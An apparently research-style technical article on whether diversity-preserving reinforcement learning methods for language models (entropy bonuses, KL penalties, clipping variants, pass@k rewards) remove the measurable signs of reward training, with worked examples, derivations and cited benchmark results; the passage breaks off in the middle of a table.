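# Whether diversity-preserving reinforcement learning erases the behavioural marks of reward optimisation

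## How reward optimisation marks a model's behaviour, and what erasing a mark would mean

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers the same question several times, a program or a second model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. This raises accuracy, but it also tends to leave measurable traces. Repeated answers to one question grow more alike, the model's probabilities concentrate on fewer options, and the trained model may solve fewer problems than the original when both are allowed many attempts. Researchers have proposed modified training methods that try to preserve the lost variety. Whether those methods also remove the evidence of reward training is a separate question, and the answer depends on what a tester measures, what access the tester has, and what counts as erasure.

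### From a base model to a reward-trained one

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces the base model. All later training is called post-training, and here it helps to treat the model as a policy, which is a probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt.

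The simplest kind of post-training is imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning. People or another model supply example responses, and training raises the probability of each one. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) write the loss in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* as the negative log-probability of the examples, summed over the dataset.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) requires a way to check answers but no example responses. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented set of post-trained models. *Tulu 3* replaced the learned reward model used in the existing method with a checking function, which gave a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for any other. The roughly 30,000 prompts came from school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. This stage came last, after supervised fine-tuning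 and a round of training on pairs of better and worse answers. It included a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which was the model as it stood when the stage began. This reference model is not the base model, so whether a measure has returned to its earlier value can depend on which of the two is used for comparison.

Much of the research on RLVR uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the current policy generates a group of responses, 64 in the *DeepSeekMath* runs, and each response receives a reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response:

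advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. The update raises the probability of those tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits how much an update can improve the objective by changing a token's probability, and a penalty term discourages the model from moving far from the reference model.

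With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage depends only on the share p of the group that is correct. In *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) give it as √((1−p)/p) for a correct response and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one. In a group of eight with two correct answers, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With only one correct answer, these become +2.65 and −0.38, so a rarer success is reinforced more strongly. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this failure as easy to mistake for convergence on a training curve.

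*DeepSeekMath* also describes imitation and reward training with one formula, which defines each method by the source of its text and the coefficient applied to that text. Supervised fine-tuning uses text from a curated dataset with a coefficient that is always 1, while GRPO uses text from the policy itself with the advantage as the coefficient. Imitation can therefore teach a response that the model would practically never have produced, but GRPO works directly only on responses that the model itself samples. Most of the marks are related to this restriction.

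### Entropy, KL divergence and pass@k

Entropy, −Σ p log p summed over the possible outcomes, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and log n when n outcomes are equally likely. All figures below use natural logarithms. Papers on reward training usually report the entropy of the next token, averaged over positions in a response. One can also compute entropy over whole solution strategies, and the two need not move together. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a model can stay uncertain about individual tokens while its finished solutions collapse to a narrow set.

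KL divergence is a measure of how far one distribution q lies from another, a:

KL(q ‖ a) = Σ q log(q / a)

The KL divergence KL(q ‖ a) is zero only when the distributions q and a are identical, and it is not symmetric. It is infinite if q gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under a, but can stay finite in the reverse case. KL penalties in reward training normally put the policy first and the reference model second.

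Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, which solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k for that prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The obvious way to measure it is to estimate p from some samples and put the estimate into this expression, but Chen and colleagues show that the result is biased. They instead draw n samples, with n at least k (they took 200), count the c correct ones, and compute

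pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all k-sized subsets of the samples that contain no correct answer. The benchmark figure is the average over prompts.

For example, suppose a model is right half the time, so its true pass@2 is 0.75, and we draw two samples. Both fail a quarter of the time and both succeed a quarter of the time, and in these cases the two methods agree, giving 0 and 1 respectively. In the remaining half, one sample succeeds, so the naive method estimates p as 0.5 and returns 0.75, while the formula returns 1. On average, the naive method gives 0.625, which is too low, and the formula gives the correct 0.75. The naive method's error is larger when k is close to n, where comparisons between a trained model and its reference tend to be most interesting.

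### One prompt, three routes

For example, a mathematics problem might have three workable solutions. The base model reaches a correct answer by route A with probability 0.20, by route B with probability 0.05 and by route C with probability 0.01, and it is wrong with probability 0.74. If the model is then trained on this prompt with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and no penalties, where should the policy end up?

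The expected reward is simply the total probability of A, B and C, so any policy that is never wrong scores 1, the maximum. Lochab and colleagues prove the general statement, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same conclusion: the objective is completely flat over the whole set of fully correct distributions. Some members of that set:

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | Entropy among correct answers | KL from base model |
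|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Base proportions kept | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Even split | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.97 |
| Everything on A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Everything on C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.61 |

Dymetman calls the policy that keeps the base proportions the filtered model. It is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. He shows that, of all distributions that give only correct answers, it is the closest to the base model in KL divergence. The even split is further from the base model than total collapse onto A is. Closeness to the base model and variety are therefore different aims, and a method that promotes one may reduce the other.

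The last four rows earn the same reward, so the training dynamics determine which one results. In a group of eight samples from the base model, route A appears 1.6 times on average, B 0.4 times and C 0.08 times. Every correct answer carries the same advantage, so A receives four times as much total reinforcement as B and twenty times as much as C. About 92% of groups contain no instance of C, and in those groups C can only fall further behind as A rises. Lochab and colleagues show that the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct routes is proportional to the difference between their probabilities, so the more probable route's lead grows faster as the difference widens. A route whose probability is far below one over the group size rarely appears in a group, and it cannot recover unless it is sampled.

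We can trace the average update in this example by treating the policy as a table of four probabilities, one each for A, B and C and one for all wrong answers. When total success reaches 0.90, A has a probability of about 0.84, B 0.05 and C just under 0.01. Nearly all of the gain has gone to A, whose share of the correct answers has risen from 77% to 93%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes only how fast the policy moves along this path. Learning also slows as the success rate rises, because at 0.90 about 43% of groups of eight are entirely correct and contribute nothing to the update.

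Lochab and colleagues ran a similar simulation, with three correct outputs among a larger number of wrong ones, and the probability ended up on whichever correct output was most likely at the start. When all outputs started equally likely, the policy collapsed onto one determined by chance during sampling. These results are for tabular policies. In a neural network, solutions share weights, and two that begin with the same steps may become more likely together, so the theorem is better evidence for the direction of the drift than for its size in any real model.

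The drift does not hurt pass@k on this prompt. The base model's pass@8 is 0.91, and every fully correct policy has a pass@8 of 1, however narrow it is. The harm comes on other prompts. Suppose that on a related problem route A leads to a wrong answer while B and C still work. The base model, with the same route preferences, succeeds on 6% of attempts and has a pass@64 of 0.98. If the trained model's complete preference for A carries over to this problem, its pass@64 is 0. Lochab and colleagues prove that the even split gives the best guarantee against losing some of the routes in this way. A fall in pass@k is therefore indirect evidence of narrowing, and a model can narrow a good deal on its training prompts before pass@k falls.

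### The marks

Five kinds of mark come up in the literature on reward training.

- Repeated answers to one prompt become more similar, in their wording and in the steps of the solution.
- The entropy of the next-token distribution falls, so that the model is nearly certain where it used to waver.
- The trained model wins at pass@1, but beyond some value of k, the crossover, the reference model's pass@k is higher.
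- The changes in probability concentrate at certain tokens and leave much of the response as the reference model would have written it.
- Responses change in length, often growing, and the model more often checks or revises its own work in the text.

*DeepSeekMath* contains an early hint of the crossover, since reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote among samples but not pass@k. Increased response length has a partly mechanical explanation. According to *OR Else* (2026), work on a variant called Dr. GRPO identified a bias in the optimisation that can favour longer responses. The increase could therefore be due as much to a detail of the algorithm as to the reward.

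The access a tester needs depends on the mark. Similarity, length and self-checking can be measured from sampled text alone, which black-box access provides. Measuring entropy requires the model's token probabilities or a great many samples. Measuring the crossover and the token-level changes also requires the reference model. Differences in sampling settings can also look like a mark. One such setting is temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw. One of Chen and colleagues' models did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A tester who compares two models at different temperatures may mistake the effect of temperature for a mark.

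### Three senses of "erased"

A developer who says that a training method preserves diversity usually means that some measure has returned to the reference model's level. In the example, the policy with the base proportions has an entropy among correct answers of 0.64, the same as the base model's, so by that measure training has left no mark. The even split has an entropy of 1.10, which makes it more diverse than the base model, and that difference is also a mark of training. In this sense, whether a mark has been erased depends on both the measure and the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of every round, so a policy could stay close to each successive reference while moving far from the base model.

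A stricter test is whether a detector falls to chance. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven detectors could pick out the prompts used to train eight models. Six existing detectors averaged between 0.42 and 0.60, close to chance, and their own, which relies on the similarity of sampled answers, averaged 0.70. An average near 0.5 can hide a signal, however. One of the six had an AUC of 0.28 on one model, which becomes 0.72 if the sign of its scores is reversed. Even when a detector does fall to chance, a better one may later find the mark, so erasure in this sense is always provisional.

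For working out how a model was trained, the most demanding comparison is with a model that learned by imitation. The reference level hardly matters here. Even very low entropy and very similar answers would not reveal reinforcement learning if imitation can produce the same profile, and there is evidence that it can. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced Olmo 3, an open model family, through its stages of training. Imitating reasoning traces from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning, while reinforcement learning straight from the base model preserved 93% of it. They measured final answers and not the reasoning before them, so the contrast might be smaller for reasoning paths. Still, someone who took low diversity as proof of reinforcement learning would have picked the wrong model. One of the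 two teachers, DeepSeek-R1, was itself trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, so imitation may also pass on some of the teacher's marks.

Access to the weights may not settle the question either. Jin and colleagues compared how far the two kinds of training rotate the main directions of a model's weight matrices and found almost identical curves. This is only modest evidence, because their paper is an early draft with editing notes still in it and the test covers two models on one card game.

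### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Detecting whether a model was trained by reinforcement learning is a different problem from detecting whether a particular prompt was in its training set, which is usually called membership detection. Research on both looks at similar answers and falling diversity, but a result about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other because they rely on different comparisons. To detect the training method, a tester needs to know how models without reward training behave. Membership detection compares prompts within a single model, so a mark that appears equally on all of them is useless.

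Zhang and colleagues' figures separate the general effect of RLVR from its effect on the prompts used in training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with RLVR and counted rigid fragments of reasoning, meaning three-word sequences from logical or algebraic steps that recur across many of the answers to one prompt. Between training steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 for prompts in the training set and from 840 to 3,476 for prompts the model had never trained on. Most of the increase therefore reflects the method in general. Only the gap between the two groups reflects training on particular prompts. At step 50 there was almost no gap, and by step 200 the count was about a third higher for the training prompts.

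Both questions differ from asking which model wrote a given text. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) finds that model-specific traces survive even in distilled models, which are trained to imitate another model's outputs. But a trace can identify a model without revealing anything about how its developer trained it.

The distinction also matters for erasure. A training method that closed the gap between 4,673 and 3,476 would hide which prompts the developer used, but the fourfold rise on unseen prompts would remain as evidence of the training method. Conversely, a method that restored variety on all but a few heavily repeated prompts could pass a general diversity test and still reveal part of the training set.

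## Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

To stop a policy from narrowing, a developer can add an entropy bonus, which rewards spread, or a KL penalty, which penalises distance from an earlier model. In an idealised setting, we can work out exactly which policy each term favours. With a right-or-wrong reward, the policy favoured by a KL penalty keeps correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. Trained models often still narrow, so most of the explanation must lie in the training process.

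### The entropy bonus

The entropy bonus subtracts α times the policy's entropy from the loss, so if two policies earn equal reward, the more spread-out one has the lower loss. If we apply the bonus to whole responses, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(reward/α). The base model doesn't appear in this formula. In the three-route example, A, B and C would become equally likely.

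The difficulty comes from the number of wrong answers. A correct response has weight exp(1/α) and a wrong one has weight 1. At α = 0.5 the correct weight is 7.4, so with three correct responses the policy would be right 96% of the time if there were one wrong response, but only 2% of the time if there were a thousand. Reaching 90% with a thousand wrong responses requires an α of about 0.125, or 0.067 with a million. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) argues more generally that valid solutions are sparse among all possible outputs, so maximising entropy over whole responses mostly spreads probability over invalid ones. In practice developers apply the bonus to next-token entropy, so these values of α don't carry over, but the tension between entropy and correctness remains.

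Experiments suggest that the usable range of entropy bonus coefficients is narrow. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect and that 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than with the other baselines. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, tried 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, and found that the largest could collapse the model. Smaller coefficients avoided the collapse, but performance could still decline as training continued, and it stayed below that of their alternative method, which uses pass@k as the reward.

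It is a little surprising that 0.005 stabilised one set of runs and could wreck another. One possible reason is that Chen, Qin and colleagues used an algorithm with a raised clipping limit, which itself increases entropy. This is only a guess, since the setups probably differ in other ways too.

### Why entropy falls, and clipping rules that slow it

Cui and colleagues tracked entropy while training 11 base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance. Without an entropy or KL term, the two quantities followed a simple curve:

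R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here R is accuracy on validation problems, H is average token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each combination of model and training data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a. The first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs were enough to predict the next 200, with a typical error of about 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding.

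To infer the amount of reward training from a model's entropy using this curve, a tester would need a and b, which an outsider doesn't have. The inference would also work only if the developer had not intervened on entropy. Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between entropy and performance once they intervened on entropy, and they caution that the curve may not be universal.

Their account of the mechanism starts from the logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities. To a first approximation, the change in entropy at one position is

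ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz)

where π is the probability of each possible token, Δz is the change in its logit, and the covariance is taken under the current probabilities. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, so that entropy is 0.50. Raising the first token's logit by 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.022, and raising the second token's logit by the same amount increases entropy by about 0.022. Under the basic policy-gradient update, Δz is proportional to the token's probability times its advantage. Entropy therefore falls when the tokens that the model already favours are also the ones that lead to reward. This is the usual situation for a reasonably competent base model, especially on easy prompts, where Cui and colleagues measured higher covariance.

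Clip-higher, from the open-source reinforcement learning system *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), weakens this effect indirectly. Standard clipping stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once that probability is 1.2 times what it was when the model generated the samples. Clip-higher raises this limit to 1.28 times. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach either limit, but a token with probability 0.01 reaches the standard limit at 0.012 and the raised limit at 0.0128. If its probability rose to the limit in every round of sampling, the rare token would need about 13 rounds to reach 0.1 under the standard rule and 10 under clip-higher. The change therefore helps successful but unlikely tokens, provided that the model samples them.

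Cui and colleagues target covariance directly. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they measured a mean covariance of 5.65 for the top 0.02% of tokens, against 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method randomly selects high-covariance tokens, about 2 in 10,000 of all tokens, and removes them from the update. KL-Cov applies a penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance to discourage movement away from the policy that generated the samples. That policy is only slightly older than the one being trained, so the penalty slows drift but doesn't hold the model close to its starting point.

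On seven mathematics benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8% with GRPO, 47.2% with clip-higher, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. At 7 billion parameters the differences were smaller, with averages from 38.6% to 40.6%. Once the baseline's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high. Clip-higher raised entropy early but later became unstable. Accuracy and entropy both improved, but neither measures how many different ways of solving a problem the model has kept.

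### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let a(y) be the reference model's probability for response y, q(y) the policy's probability and r(y) the reward. With a penalty of strength β, the objective is

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q ‖ a)

To find the best policy, define

q*(y) = a(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of a(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

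J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and equals zero only when q = q*, so q* is the unique optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the same result and also states that the negative KL divergence equals the policy's entropy plus the average log-probability of its responses under the reference model. A KL penalty is therefore an entropy bonus combined with a preference for responses that are likely under the reference model.

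With a reward of 1 or 0, every correct response gets the same multiplier, exp(1/β). Taking the base model as the reference in the three-route example gives these optima:

| β | Multiplier | A | B | C | All correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.376 | 0.094 | 0.019 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.555 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
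| 0.2 | 148 | 0.755 | 0.189 | 0.038 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The ratio A:B:C is 20:5:1 in every row, and the entropy among correct answers stays at 0.64. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches Dymetman's filtered model. So at the exact optimum, a tester would find no narrowing among correct answers under any nonzero penalty, however weak.

### Single-mode targets

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that the reward, the reference model and the penalty together define a target distribution, and that this target is concentrated under common settings such as weak regularisation and equal verifiable rewards (the conditions in the table). In their view, changing the optimiser can't fix this, because the objective itself causes the collapse.

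The two results are compatible because they use different standards for collapse. The optimum preserves the base model's relative probabilities among correct answers. If the base model is a thousand times more likely to give correct answer A than correct answer C, so is the optimum. A developer who hoped for several solutions would reasonably call that a collapse, but the distribution over correct answers is no narrower than the base model's.

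Unequal rewards do narrow the distribution of responses. The ratio of two responses' probabilities changes by a factor of exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. If a small length penalty lowers the reward for route B from 1 to 0.95, the ratio of A to B rises from 4 to only 4.4 at β = 0.5, but to about 590 at β = 0.01. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general version for whole strategies: if the gap between the best strategy and the next best is large enough relative to β, nearly all the probability goes to one strategy despite a fixed KL penalty. The same holds for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL.

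For binary rewards, the theorem's implications depend on what the policy can change. If A succeeds on 90% of attempts and B on 80%, and the policy can only choose between them, then at β = 0.01 the optimum multiplies the ratio of A to B by about 22,000. If the policy can also learn to avoid the failed attempts within each strategy, the factor is only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13. The theorem treats each strategy's reward as fixed, so it describes a model that changes its choice of strategy faster than it improves its execution, which seems plausible for at least part of training.

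GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, rescales the rewards so that every high-reward region receives substantial probability. According to the formula for the optimum, making C as likely as A at β = 0.5 would require raising C's reward by 0.5 × log 20, or about 1.5, which is more than the reward for being correct. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved diversity and performance in language models and in models that generate chemical structures, with either direction of KL.

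### Why training misses the optimum

Reinforcement learning is often run without a KL penalty. Cui and colleagues set it to zero by default, Lochab and colleagues did the same in their experiments, and Karouzos and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 had none. The practical reason is that when Cui and colleagues added a penalty towards the reference model, entropy stabilised but accuracy got worse. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective counteracts the drift towards the most common route.

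A small penalty may not change much. If the policy that keeps the base proportions and is always correct moves all of C's probability to A, its KL divergence from the base model rises by only 0.04. At β = 0.01, losing a whole route therefore increases the penalty by 0.0004 in units of reward, far less than the chance variation in a group of eight samples. Algorithms also usually estimate this form of KL from the policy's own responses, so once C has almost disappeared from them, the penalty gives little direct signal to bring it back.

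*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the penalty merely opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning. In an exact calculation, any positive β would be enough to prevent collapse, so the need for tuning is a sign of how far real training is from the ideal case.

### Schedules and reference resets

A developer can also vary β during a run. A strong early penalty might preserve rare routes while entropy is falling fastest, and a weak later one would then allow accuracy to rise. The order of the values matters because the run is finite. In theory, the optimum depends only on the current objective, so only the final value of β would matter.

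Another option is to replace the reference model with the current policy from time to time, as in iterative GRPO and in ProRL, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning runs. Each reset lets the policy move further. If every round reached its optimum at β = 0.5, the share of correct answers in the example would go from 0.26 to 0.72, then 0.95, then 0.99. In general, m rounds have the same optimum as one round with a penalty of β/m.

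This process preserves the route proportions only if each round reaches its optimum. Suppose the ratio of A to C has drifted from 20 to 100 by the end of the first round. After the reset, 100 is the new reference ratio, and the penalty discourages a return to 20. Small losses of variety can therefore accumulate over several rounds, and a comparison with the latest reference would miss most of them.

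### Mass-covering divergences

The usual penalty, KL(q ‖ a), is called reverse KL. Forward KL swaps the two distributions. It becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything the reference model can produce, so researchers call it mass-covering. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame reverse KL for much of the loss of diversity and argue that in theory it forces the policy towards a single solution.

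The optimum above doesn't support that theoretical claim for binary rewards. With forward KL, the optimal policy is

q(y) = β a(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-route example at β = 0.5, λ is about 1.19 and the policy is correct 69% of the time, again with A:B:C at 20:5:1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the same proportions, because in each case the ratio of q(y) to a(y) depends only on the reward. Any practical advantage of forward KL must come from how training proceeds.

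Sampling probably explains this. Forward KL averages over responses from the reference model, so route C appears in about one of every hundred reference samples, even if the policy has nearly stopped producing it. Li and colleagues build their method, DPH-RL, on such samples. Before training, they draw eight responses to each prompt from the initial model. Prompts with at least 6 of 8 correct responses for Llama, or 7 of 8 for Qwen, go into a "near-perfect" set, provided one more sample is also correct. The other prompts get ordinary reward training with no KL penalty. On the near-perfect prompts, the loss is only the divergence from the initial model. In the forward-KL version, this trains the policy to imitate the initial model's correct answers, so the method is partly supervised fine-tuning.

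They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and tested it on Bird, the benchmark that matched the training data, and on Spider, which covers other domains. "Greedy" below means accuracy when the model always picks its most probable token, and all figures are percentages:

| Method | Bird greedy | Bird pass@8 | Bird pass@16 | Spider greedy | Spider pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
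| Initial model | 42.4 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 69.8 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon on all prompts | 57.4 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

On Bird, GRPO has fallen behind the initial model by the time k, the number of attempts, reaches 8. Both versions of DPH-RL only delay this crossover, as they are still ahead at 8 attempts but behind by 16. Reverse KL does about as well as forward KL here, and its weakness appears mainly on unfamiliar tasks. Applying the Jensen–Shannon loss to every prompt removes the crossover on Bird, at least up to 16 attempts, but greedy accuracy drops below GRPO's. Even then, Spider pass@16 is still about three points below the initial model's.

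After forward-KL training, the mark is faintest outside the training domain. When Li and colleagues gave the query-trained models mathematics problems with 8 to 64 attempts, the average pass@k was 60.4% for the initial model, 52.4% for GRPO, 48.5% for reverse KL and 61.0% for DPH-RL with forward KL. From these averages alone, a tester would see a clear difference from the initial model after GRPO and almost none after forward-KL training.

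Results on mathematics were more mixed. Averaged over seven benchmarks, pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 65.4% before training, 67.7% after GRPO and 70.7% with the Jensen–Shannon version. On AIME 2025, pass@64 fell from 56.7% to 53.3% with the Jensen–Shannon version, compared with 50.0% for GRPO and 40.0% for reverse KL. The competition has only 30 problems, so the smallest of these drops is a single problem.

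### Does preserved entropy mean preserved variety?

Average token entropy can stay constant while a model loses every method but one. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, of which 5 determine the method and 95 affect only the wording. In the base model, entropy is 1.0 at each method token and 0.30 at each wording token, for an average of 0.335. If entropy falls to zero at the method tokens during training and rises to 0.353 at the wording tokens, the average is still 0.335, even though the model no longer has any choice between methods and its freedom of wording has barely increased.

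Wrong answers can also hide the loss. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split average token entropy into parts from successful and failed responses, each weighted by how often it occurs. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six objectives, including GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. In all 12 final models, failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones. Since harder questions produce more failures, they also compared successes and failures on the same questions, and the difference remained statistically clear in 10 of the 12 models. A method that keeps overall entropy high may therefore be keeping much of it in failed responses.

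To measure variety among solutions, Yu and colleagues grouped valid correct responses by core strategy and computed the exponential of the entropy over the groups, which they call the effective number of modes. In the three-route example, this is 1.9 for the base model, 3 for an even split and 1 for total collapse. Every final model for which they could report the measure scored lower than its starting point. This is fairly direct evidence that preserved entropy doesn't prove the mark is gone. Each configuration had only one training run of one epoch, so the loss of variety is more certain than its size for any particular method.

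Low entropy is an equally poor guide to performance. In the same experiments, an objective called GTPO pushed entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, and the larger model still solved 71% of the problems on the MATH500 benchmark. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy and one of the lowest final entropies. At 7 billion, however, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, while its responses grew until they hit the length limit.

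Text-based measures of variety can disagree similarly. Karouzos and colleagues found that on creative-writing prompts, the final reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored 0.80 for variety of wording, up from 0.23 in the base model, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Most of that change came from supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't a mark of reward training. But it shows that a model can vary its phrasing greatly while repeating the same content.

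However, some evidence suggests that higher entropy can accompany a real gain in variety. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a method called ProGRPO kept entropy higher than GRPO did and produced more varied correct solutions to the AIME 2024 problems. These solutions were more varied on a measure of meaning but slightly less varied in their two-word sequences, so random wording is unlikely to explain the gain. But the comparison is with GRPO, so a model trained with ProGRPO could still be less varied than its base model.

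## Training on pass@k and the comparison of pass@k curves

Entropy is a poor guide to how much useful variety a model keeps, so researchers often look at which problems it can still solve in many attempts. If training has removed methods that some problems need, the reference model should overtake the trained model once both get enough attempts. Developers can train against this crossover directly by using pass@k as the reward. In published experiments, this often removes the crossover at the values of k tested, though not on every benchmark. A model without a crossover may still have lost useful variety.

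### The crossover test

To run the test, we sample many answers from both models to every problem in a benchmark, using the same settings, and plot pass@k against k. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy when k = 1 and, at large k, approaches the share of problems that the model has any realistic chance of solving.

Suppose half of a benchmark's problems are easy and half are hard. The reference model solves the easy ones 50% of the time and the hard ones 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to 0.5%. At k = 1, the trained model scores 45% and the reference model 26%. The trained model is still slightly ahead at k = 4, but the reference model is ahead at k = 5 and leads by 96% to 74% at k = 128.

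The crossover here comes entirely from the hard problems, where the success rate fell to a quarter of its earlier value. The test detects a drop in success on particular problems but does not measure how the model solves the others.

### The original finding and two replies

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the test prominent in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. They compared RLVR-trained models with their base models in mathematics, using Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, and also tested code generation and visual reasoning. The largest k was 1,024 on the AIME 2024 competition and in the low hundreds on most other benchmarks. The trained models generally scored higher than their base models at k = 1 and lower at large k. On the Minerva benchmark of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter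 base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model's existing solutions more likely and does not add new ones.

One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would solve about 3% of problems with 32 attempts and 64% with 1,024. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to the hardest problems and found sound reasoning for most of those problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was right and a second language model judged the reasoning correct. On AIME, the trained model then stayed ahead of the base model at every k they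 tried.

The objection about guessing is strong for AIME at k = 1,024 but much weaker elsewhere. A program that passes a set of tests is hard to produce by guessing, and Yue and colleagues found that the pass@k curves also cross on coding tasks. Guessing also matters little at small k, and in the database-query experiments with DPH-RL, the model trained with ordinary GRPO had already fallen behind the initial model by k = 8.

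The other reply came from ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had, but on some mathematics benchmarks pass@k at large k stayed level or fell. The starting model was also a distilled reasoning model rather than a base model, so the experiment doesn't directly contradict Yue and colleagues. Still, it makes it hard to defend a general claim that RLVR can never extend a model's range.

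### The gradient of pass@k

For one prompt with success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Differentiating gives

∇ pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p

The last factor is the gradient for pass@1. The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that k − 1 other attempts all fail. One more success adds nothing to pass@k if another attempt has already succeeded. The multiplier k(1 − p)^(k−1) behaves as follows:

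| Success rate p | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
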